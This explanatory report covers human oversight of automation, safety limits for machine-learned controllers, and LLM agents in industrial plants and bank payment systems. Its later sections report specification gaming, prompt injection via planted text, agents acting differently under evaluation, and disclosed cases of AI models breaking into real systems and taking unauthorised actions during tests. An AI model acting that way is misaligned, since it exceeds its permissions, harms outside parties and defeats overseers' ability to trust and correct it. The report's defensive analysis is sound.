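In 10,000 cases there will be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, an operator will spend more than eight hours finding one real event. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 99 times out of 100, so operators can easily fall into this habit and find it hard to break.

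Catching every real event would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because nearly all the alarms come from the 9,999 in 10,000 cases in which nothing is wrong. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make about half the alarms real. Requiring two independent alarms to agree would have the same effect, although the pair would miss 2 per cent of real events instead of 1 per cent. The improvement would largely disappear if the same dirt or electrical noise set off both alarms.

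### When intervention makes things worse

People who review a machine's decisions can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of the errors but also overrides 1 per cent of the correct decisions, which adds 999 new errors. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 1,019. To reduce the total, the reviewer would have to wrongly override fewer than about one in 1,250 correct decisions.

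The same reviewer would help greatly with a worse machine. If the machine got 5,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer would correct 4,000 of those errors and add 950, leaving 1,950. Reviewing the better machine can also be worthwhile if each of its errors does more than about 12 times as much harm as a mistaken override. A fuel depot, for example, might accept a dozen needless shutdowns to prevent one explosion. But an override can itself cause serious harm, as it did at Three Mile Island.

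Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Taking over

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delays were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. The amount of control they had been exercising strongly affected how much understanding they lost.

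For cars, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated vehicles take about 15 seconds to resume control, and that it can be 40 seconds before the car is fully stable. Findings on drivers who are supposed to supervise a partly automated car are less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving. Results on how often drivers look away from the road are also mixed.

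In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated correlations on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51) and worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34). It was also associated with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). Because they used rankings, their results show the direction of these effects but not their size.

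Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The harm after a failure was greatest when machines chose the action as well as analysing information. The correlation in that case was −0.90, though not all six experiments behind this comparison measured takeover.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-plant simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse.

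Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation guided operators through procedures and never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, which working automation should help operators handle. The awareness test covered which readings were important but not their current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they were more out of the loop with more automation. These objections are strong, but they don't prove that the lumberjack effect occurs in such crews. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory trends may not apply to them at all. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is collecting data from both operators and novices on nuclear tasks, which could help settle the question.

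### What helps

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 per cent), about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students with ordinary training. The training did not significantly reduce omission errors.

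Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Having a second crew member did not help either. But the co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, and they might have caught more errors if watching had been their only job.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Skitka's results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". People may also learn more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation varied in reliability stayed much more alert. No plant would make its controls unreliable to keep operators alert, and Bainbridge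 warned that operators would stop trusting a computer whose failure rate was artificially raised. Trainers can stage failures in a simulator instead, but the experiments did not test whether the alertness lasts once people return to dependable equipment.

Requiring approval keeps the operator involved in each decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with a system in which the computer found and identified a target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots who controlled the release responded faster on a monitoring task. This fits Onnasch's finding that people cope worst after a failure when the machine has been choosing the actions. However, the study did not compare approval with a veto, and fast responses are not necessarily correct. Operators can also approve the wrong action, as when a Patriot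 crew mistook a Tornado for a missile and shot it down.

Evidence that better displays help operators is weak. Onnasch and her colleagues looked for a benefit across their 18 experiments and found none, though they had too few studies to rule one out. Bainbridge suggested showing operators the target value beside the actual one, but noted that they will not keep watching a display for a very unlikely fault, and that a computer that has the target value could sound the alarm itself.

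Her remedy for fading skill was a short period of manual control in every shift. Parasuraman and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had 24 young adults alternate between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, and people returned to manual control without a lasting loss. But ten minutes is far too short for a skill to fade, so the experiment is weak evidence about operators who have only monitored for years. Hawley and colleagues name skill decay and loss of awareness as the two main problems in supervising automated air defences.

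Bainbridge recommended simulators where manual control of the real process is impractical. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so she wanted trainers to teach general problem-solving instead of a fixed response to each emergency.

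## Keeping machine learning within fixed limits

Engineers can read a conventional controller's program to check it, but a controller built by machine learning has no such program. Its designers choose a goal and a set of examples or a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the results are good enough. Nobody can check those numbers one by one, so engineers usually keep a learned controller within fixed limits and leave the plant's existing trips in place.

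### Why learned behaviour is hard to certify

For a fixed-rule trip, an engineer can write the requirement "close the inlet at 95 per cent", find the code that implements it, and test that code. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that explains why this is harder for machine learning. The choice of training data largely replaces the written specification. A designer may want a vehicle to detect every pedestrian, but it is difficult to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair, and the model cannot learn what the data leave out.

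Hazards are also hard to treat separately in machine learning. A programmer can add a rule for one hazard and test it alone, but training examples added for one hazard may change how a model responds to others. In reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and receives a score for the results, the program may find a way to score well without doing its job. TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, so it follows them and misses events elsewhere.

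A model can also give a wrong output with high confidence when an input is unlike its training data. Checking each variable against a permitted range may not catch such inputs, because a temperature and a flow rate can both be normal but in a combination that never occurred in training. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that average performance is a weak guide when rare events cause most of the damage. They cite Waymo's 2025 recall of self-driving cars over a software fault that could make the cars pass stopped school buses.

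Conditions also change after testing. A replacement sensor may give slightly different readings from the one used in training. A machine may also start to run faster, making a distance the model learned to treat as safe for a worker too short, even though the sensors work as before. Retraining can correct this, but engineers then have to repeat at least some of the tests on the new controller.

Testing alone is a slow way to prove reliability. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than one demand in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives one in a billion per flight hour as the threshold for the rarest failures in commercial aviation. Showing by testing that a system meets this threshold would take 3 billion hours,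 or about 340,000 years. Simulators can run many tests at once, but the results count only if the simulated conditions resemble the real ones. The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, but there engineers can also use the written logic as evidence.

### What the standards allow

IEC 61508, the standard behind the integrity levels for trips, grades techniques for designing safety software. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, the 2010 edition rates AI as not recommended above level 1 and is neutral on it at level 1. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it. The entry for AI covers only AI that corrects faults within safety software, so it does not prevent a plant from using a learned controller for ordinary control beside a separate trip. According to TR 5469, the entry is under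 review.

TR 5469 itself sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function, such as a trip.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Can it keep learning in service? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inside the safety function, making decisions or running diagnostics | No |
| B | Used only to develop the safety function | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | Yes |

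The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as further testing and monitoring. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III, so the report gives no way to use it at levels A to C. Any class is acceptable at level D.

A learned controller for a tank will often be at level C, even if the trip has its own sensor and valve, because the controller affects how often the trip has to act. The single-channel trip from the earlier example fails once in 114 demands, so a tank whose controller fails once in ten years overflows about once in 1,100 years. If a learned controller pushes the level to the trip point once a year, the tank overflows once in 114 years, even though the trip is unchanged.

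TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a design tool. Companies will use it alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

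A written standard will not by itself solve the technical problem of verifying machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, which Ladkin (2024) calls an open question in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. Railway engineers are also proceeding cautiously. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard that would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical.

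### A simple controller in reserve

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

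Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce runtime assurance, in which a verified monitor overrides an unverified controller before it can leave safe limits. In the F-16, the unverified controller was the pilot, and the monitor had to predict only that the aircraft would soon hit the ground, not determine why the pilot had stopped flying. For the same reason, engineers can add a monitor to a neural network without understanding the network, and can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again.

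The best-known version is the Simplex design. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making it verifiable.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can now prevent the crash. The monitor therefore needs a boundary well inside the limit.

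Suppose a tank's limit is 10 metres, nothing is flowing out, and the simple controller just closes the inlet valve. The level is rising by 0.2 metres a minute, the monitor takes half a minute to react, and the valve takes two minutes to close. The level will rise 0.1 metres before the valve moves and about 0.2 metres while it closes, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller by the time the level reaches 9.7 metres. If the level is rising half as fast, the monitor can wait until 9.85 metres.

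For more complicated machines, engineers estimate the region of attraction, the set of conditions from which a controller will bring the system back to a stable state. One method is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. The estimate is conservative because it always lies inside the true region.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used this method to balance an upright pendulum, which falls over without constant correction. They ran the neural network and the simple controller on one chip, in two isolated software environments, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not disable the backup. The monitor could also switch to the backup if the network's output arrived late, a common problem because neural networks vary in computing time.

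They also tested a wheeled rover, but could not write equations that covered every danger it might meet. Instead, they used limits an engineer might choose by judgement, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The backup handled the networks' unsafe behaviour in both the rover and the pendulum. But the rover's limits have a weaker mathematical basis, and most real environments are more like the rover's.

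Switching repeatedly between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller keeps it stable on its own. A common remedy is to wait until the system is well inside the boundary before returning control to the network.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the simple controller also determines how much freedom the learned one can have. If the simple controller can recover from only a narrow range of conditions, the monitor has to switch to it early. They widened the range by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and letting the system choose one to suit the situation. A controller trained to imitate examples did most of the steering, and the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults.

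### The barrier condition

Simplex replaces the learned controller's output completely. A safety filter adjusts it only as much as necessary, often by means of a control barrier condition. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. The idea is that the closer a system is to its limit, the more slowly it may approach it. For a tank with a limit of 10 metres and a level of x metres, the condition is:

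rate of rise ≤ α × (10 − x)

The constant α determines how early the filter starts to intervene. With α at 0.1 per minute, the limits are:

| Level (m) | Fastest permitted rise (m per minute) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 10.2 | Must fall by at least 0.02 |

Even if the level always rises as fast as the rule allows, it never reaches 10 metres, because the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to its size:

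gap after t minutes = starting gap × e^(−0.1t)

Starting from 9.5 metres, the gap is 18 centimetres after ten minutes and 2.5 centimetres after thirty. The last row of the table shows that the same condition also brings the level back if a disturbance pushes it over the limit.

To apply the rule, the filter must convert the permitted rate of rise into a valve setting. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, and 3 cubic metres a minute are flowing out. At a level of 9.5 metres, the permitted rise of 0.05 metres a minute takes 1 cubic metre a minute, so the inlet may admit up to 4 cubic metres a minute. The filter leaves the learned controller's setting alone if it would admit 3.5, but reduces the flow to 4 if it would admit 6.

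These filters have drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues describe the filters' corrections as smooth, but Jäger and colleagues warn that they can cause chattering, or rapid back-and-forth adjustment. The simple version for the tank also assumes that the valve responds immediately. A valve that takes two minutes to close needs a more complex condition that accounts for the delay.

### Testing the limits

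A barrier's guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the plant is. If the filter uses an outflow estimate of 3 cubic metres a minute but the true outflow is only 2, it will still let in 4 when the level is 9.5 metres, and the level will rise by 0.1 metres a minute, twice the permitted rate. The level will settle at 10.5 metres, where the inflow the filter allows equals the true outflow. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives the general result that a system subject to disturbances stays within a looser limit than the original one. Engineers could set the filter's limit at 9.5 metres to keep the true level at or below 10, but only if they know that the outflow estimate is never wrong by more than 1 cubic metre a minute.

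A faulty sensor can remove even this looser protection. If the gauge sticks at 9 metres, the filter will keep allowing a rise of 0.1 metres a minute, and the tank could reach its limit in ten minutes and then overflow, even though the filter's mathematics is correct. A learned controller therefore needs a separate trip with its own sensor, just as an ordinary controller does.

Extra margin can also remove the benefit of using a learned controller. If the controller saves energy by running the tank between 9.5 and 10 metres, a limit of 9.5 metres eliminates the saving. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the learned component merely mimics the limiter. The company would then pay to train and maintain a model whose output it almost never uses.

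Fixed limits are harder to apply to a process with no safe state to fall back on. A controller can usually stop filling a tank, but a missile battery has no equivalent, because holding fire protects a misidentified airliner but leaves a ship undefended against a real missile. A barrier also needs a margin that sensors can measure, and no instrument measures how close an aircraft is to being hostile. Fixed limits can still prevent some errors, as Patriot's IFF check does when it works, but that check did not stop a Patriot battery from shooting down the Tornado.

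A grid close to collapse presents a different difficulty, because disconnecting a solar plant makes that plant safe but can bring the rest of the grid closer to collapse, as happened in Spain in 2025. A backup controller for the whole grid would have to act while recovery was still possible, and Spain's operators could not tell at what point it would become impossible.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend full automation for preventing electrical cascades, where people are too slow, if engineers assure its safety by design. They also argue that AI performs poorly in cascading failures that go beyond its training assumptions. Together, these points support using tested protection rules for the fastest actions and keeping learning to slower tasks or narrow limits. Their paper is a conceptual framework, and measured results from learned controllers running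 live power grids are hard to find.

### Learned controllers in service

The best measured results come from cooling systems and chemical plants, where engineers can usually return to conventional control. In 2016 Google reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent, and in 2018 it let its software adjust the equipment directly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics questioned whether others could reproduce the 2016 result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may have chosen settings by using a model to predict their effects.

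The survey includes live trials in two commercial buildings, where the controller chose twelve equipment settings and switched machines on and off. It could ensure that its settings stayed within limits, but could only predict whether later sensor readings would.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 result in which a more recent system reduced energy use in a working data centre by 14 to 21 per cent. The system learned from recorded data, which avoids trying risky settings on live equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that was trained on examples and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. This approach reduced overheating much more than lowering the controller's score for unsafe behaviour did, which supports using explicit limits.

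The longest industrial record is from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there adjusted two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, a problem conventional control had not solved. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the controller, reported that it used reinforcement learning to run the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that all the product met its specifications. In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing (Yokogawa, 2023).

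Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how engineers trained the controller in a simulator and checked its behaviour against plant data. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. When it took direct control, it had to stay within rule-based limits, and the plant kept its alarms and interlocks, which block dangerous actions. Operators could also switch the controller off.

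ENEOS says that the controller used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 degrees Celsius over the year. Under manual control, people adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, so the result does not show that machine learning would save as much where conventional controllers already work well. ENEOS deliberately avoided replacing such controllers.

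Yokogawa (2025) reports a later, larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning agents now control the removal of acid gases. Engineers again trained the agents in a simulator before introducing them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. Initial results show that use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) fell by 10 to 15 per cent and use of electricity by about 5 per cent. Operators also intervened much less often, but the evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa published these figures.

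By 2026 the controller at Yokkaichi had run for more than four years without a problem that ENEOS attributed to the model. This record is good evidence that the controller is useful in daily operation, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, so ENEOS has good reason to keep its interlocks. If rare failures occur at random, four years without one rules out only rates above about 0.75 a year, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the controller fails less than once in ten years would take about 30 trouble-free years with no major change to the plant or the model.

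## AI agents in plants and payment systems

The learned controller at Yokkaichi adjusts two valves, so engineers can write a numerical limit for each. Such limits are much harder to write for an AI agent built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. People give the agent a goal in ordinary language, and it works out the steps and carries them out with whatever software tools its owner has connected. Such an agent has open-ended autonomy even if a person watches everything it does.

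### Instructions in ordinary language

A PLC with a setpoint of 60 per cent can respond only by moving its valve. An agent with access to the plant's SCADA system has more options. If told to "stop the high-level alarms on this tank", it could close the inlet or open the drain, but it could also raise the alarm limit to 100 per cent, which would stop the alarms and make an overflow more likely. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, gives the example of an agent that is meant to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

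Engineers can test a valve controller at every setting that matters, but an AI agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion. Although most would be pointless, nobody can list all the harmful ones in advance.

The same instruction can also lead to different actions on different occasions. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight others, explains that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. Other text in the model's input and changes in its surroundings can also alter its actions. By contrast, a PLC with the same program, inputs and stored values gives the same output every time, so each case needs only one test. An agent that does something harmful in one run out of 50, on average,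 still has about a 36 per cent chance of passing 50 tests in a row. ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety.

Another difference is that an agent's inputs can contain instructions. A faulty gauge can give a PLC a false level but can't make it run a different program. An agent may read emails, manuals and maintenance logs, and an attacker can redirect it by planting a sentence in one of them, a technique known as prompt injection. People with ordinary access can also misuse an agent. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its owner gave it permission to change files throughout the system. Narrower permissions would have protected the logs however the insider phrased the request.

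### Where AI fits in a plant

The CISA guidance comes from nine agencies in seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sorts uses of AI by Purdue level and includes both established and potential uses.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Supply data for training models |
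| 1 | PLCs | Small, ready-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA screens and alarms | Models look for early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide records | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business computers | Agents and language models improve office workflows and analyse plant data |

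Language models therefore belong mainly in the office, perhaps working on data copied out of the plant. CISA and its partners write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An agent that receives only copied data cannot open a valve, whatever instructions it receives.

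The agencies do not prohibit AI from actively controlling equipment without a human in the loop, but they advise operators to limit it because problems can escalate before anyone notices. The controller at Yokkaichi acts without approval, and asking operators to approve each adjustment would give them back much of the work it was meant to take over.

The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that determine when to switch. A conventional controller can take over almost immediately if engineers keep it ready, as in runtime assurance. Manual control, however, depends on people who may be out of practice, a risk the agencies acknowledge. Few practitioners in the SANS survey were confident of running safely by hand for more than two days.

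The guidance is voluntary, and owners who want to follow it have few standards to work from. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards plants require. They also leave open whether current methods of explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. The forthcoming ISO/IEC TS 22440 should fill part of this gap, but only for safety functions.

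As in air defence, a human supervisor may approve a plausible recommendation without independent evidence. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's science agency, describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the network. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. The operator, short of time, accepts it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked independent evidence for the recommendation they approved. Thapa and colleagues favour "bounded deployment", which combines human approval with narrow permissions, isolation and a way to reverse changes.

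ASD's ACSC wants designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. It suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Extra agents may add less protection than they seem to, because their failures can have a common cause. If two agents each miss 1 per cent of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one bad action in 10,000. If 10 per cent of their failures have a common cause, the same share as in the two-channel trip, both will miss about one in 925. For two copies of the same language model, that share could easily be higher.

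### Ten dollars and an urgent payment

A bank's cash manager decides how much money to make available for settlement each day and which payments to send first. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, tested whether a general-purpose language model could do a simple version of this job. They describe five levels of agent.

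| Level | Name | What the software does | What the cash manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Sends rule-based alerts and answers balance queries | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Assistant | Recommends actions, such as moving money | Carries them out |
| 3 | Operator | Runs predefined workflows, such as routing non-urgent payments | Sets the rules |
| 4 | Actor | Changes priorities and strategy as conditions change | Sets risk limits |
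| 5 | Agent | Manages the day's payments and liquidity from start to finish | Provides minimal oversight |

Banks already use fixed rules for much of level 3. The main experiments were at level 2 and used OpenAI's o3 model through ChatGPT, which had no special training in payments.

In the first scenario, the bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. In all ten runs, the model recommended delaying both small payments to keep the full $10 available. Changing "urgent" to "important", or scaling the amounts up to billions, made no difference. When Aldasoro and Desai stated the probability of the urgent payment and lowered it from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the model gave the same answer every time. At 0.25 per cent it did so in nine runs out of ten, and at 0.1 per cent in seven.

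Such consistency does not make the answer right. Let p be the probability of the urgent payment, U the cost of delaying each urgent dollar and S the cost of delaying each ordinary dollar. If the bank cannot borrow, holding back the two small payments is worthwhile only if:

10 × p × U > 2 × S

At a probability of 50 per cent, holding back makes sense even if delaying an urgent payment costs only half as much per dollar as delaying an ordinary one. At 0.5 per cent, it would have to cost more than 40 times as much. That might be true of a payment to CLS before Asian markets close, but the prompt gave the model no costs. The model was consistently cautious, but Aldasoro and Desai had no correct answer to compare its choices with.

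The second scenario added an incoming payment. The bank had $10, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90 per cent chance of receiving $2 and a 50 per cent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In nine runs out of ten, the model sent the $1 and held the $2. Aldasoro and Desai rightly call this not fully optimal. Sending the $2 payment instead would have settled twice as much for the same risk. After sending either payment, the bank could cover the urgent one only if the incoming $2 arrived, because it would have at least $10 with that money and only $9 or $8 without it.

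In the third scenario, the model had to decide how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5 per cent. It had to pay $5 in the first period and had a 90 per cent chance of needing to make an urgent $10 payment in the second. It also had a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5 in each period. Delaying payments cost money, and the bank would have to borrow at a higher rate if it was still short in the third period. The model set aside $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two.

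A summary of the model's reasoning gave a probability of 0.00045 for having to borrow if both incoming payments failed. But one missing payment is enough to leave the bank $5 short, and the chance of that happening together with the urgent payment is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8 per cent. Setting aside $5 was still sensible, because setting aside another $5 would cost 7.5 cents every time to prevent a shortage that occurs about one time in 56. A cash manager who checked only the recommendation would have missed the error in the reasoning.

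Aldasoro and Desai also tried level 3. They had ChatGPT's agent mode open an online form and answer multiple-choice questions, some of which described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form by itself and tended to ask for human help with the suspicious cases. A fixed value cap would also have stopped those transfers.

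### One bank, ten runs

Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the model's consistency fell slightly as the scenarios became more complex, from ten matching answers out of ten to nine and then eight. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Even with ten matching answers out of ten, the true deviation rate could be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A bank would want a far lower rate before letting an agent send irreversible payments.

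The experiment did not compare the model with human cash managers or with a simple rule. CHAPS already lets a bank reserve part of its balance for urgent payments, which would produce the same answer to the first scenario every time. A language model would be more useful when the relevant information is in a client's email or a news report. But reading such material would expose it to prompt injection, which the scenarios did not include.

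The scenarios also involved only one bank. If every bank held back small payments in case an urgent one arrived, each would receive less money from the others, and payments could gridlock. Aldasoro and Desai list synchronised behaviour among similar automated systems as a risk and suggest simulating many agents together. Banks that bought the same model might all become cautious at once, even though each decision looked prudent on its own.

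### The EU's rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would turn part of this advice on supervision into law. It treats AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. A learned controller on a gas network could meet the second test even if separate equipment provided the trip. However, the Act's preamble suggests a narrower meaning, because it describes the safety components of infrastructure as parts the system can function without.

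Payment systems are missing from that list. Aldasoro and Desai say the Act's requirements apply especially to critical financial decisions, but the list's finance entries cover judgements about individuals, such as their creditworthiness or the price of their life insurance. An agent managing a bank's settlement balance would probably fall outside those entries.

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control. The Article generally requires two people to approve an action in advance, but only for remote biometric identification, so a human on the loop is enough for infrastructure.

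A stop button has to work, and someone has to know when to press it. The on-screen button at Buncefield did not work. Article 14 also requires companies to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's experiments suggest that training overseers about specific errors would help more than reminding them to verify the output.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Industrial equipment can run for decades, so some plants may use exempt systems for a long time.

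### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that the testers had told the models they were in an offline simulation. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

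There should have been no network connection, but there was one, so the only remaining limit was a description of the surroundings, which was false. An instruction such as "never change settings on the live plant" has the same weakness, because an agent can obey it only if it can tell the live plant from a simulator, and engineers build simulators to resemble the plant as closely as possible. A read-only account, a cap on the setpoint inside the PLC, or a separate trip works whether or not the agent can tell the two apart.

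In a settlement system, the balance check would stop an agent from spending money its bank does not have, but not from paying the wrong recipient. An agent with valid credentials could send messages as convincing as those the Bangladesh Bank thieves sent.

According to TechRadar, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. In one, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A right to stop an agent is of little use until someone notices what it has done. These cases came from companies that were deliberately testing very capable models, often on hacking tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent that schedules maintenance would fail.

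*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued on 16 October 2026, uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what most earlier guidance calls AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. Its examples include moving physical actuators and making financial transactions without authorisation.

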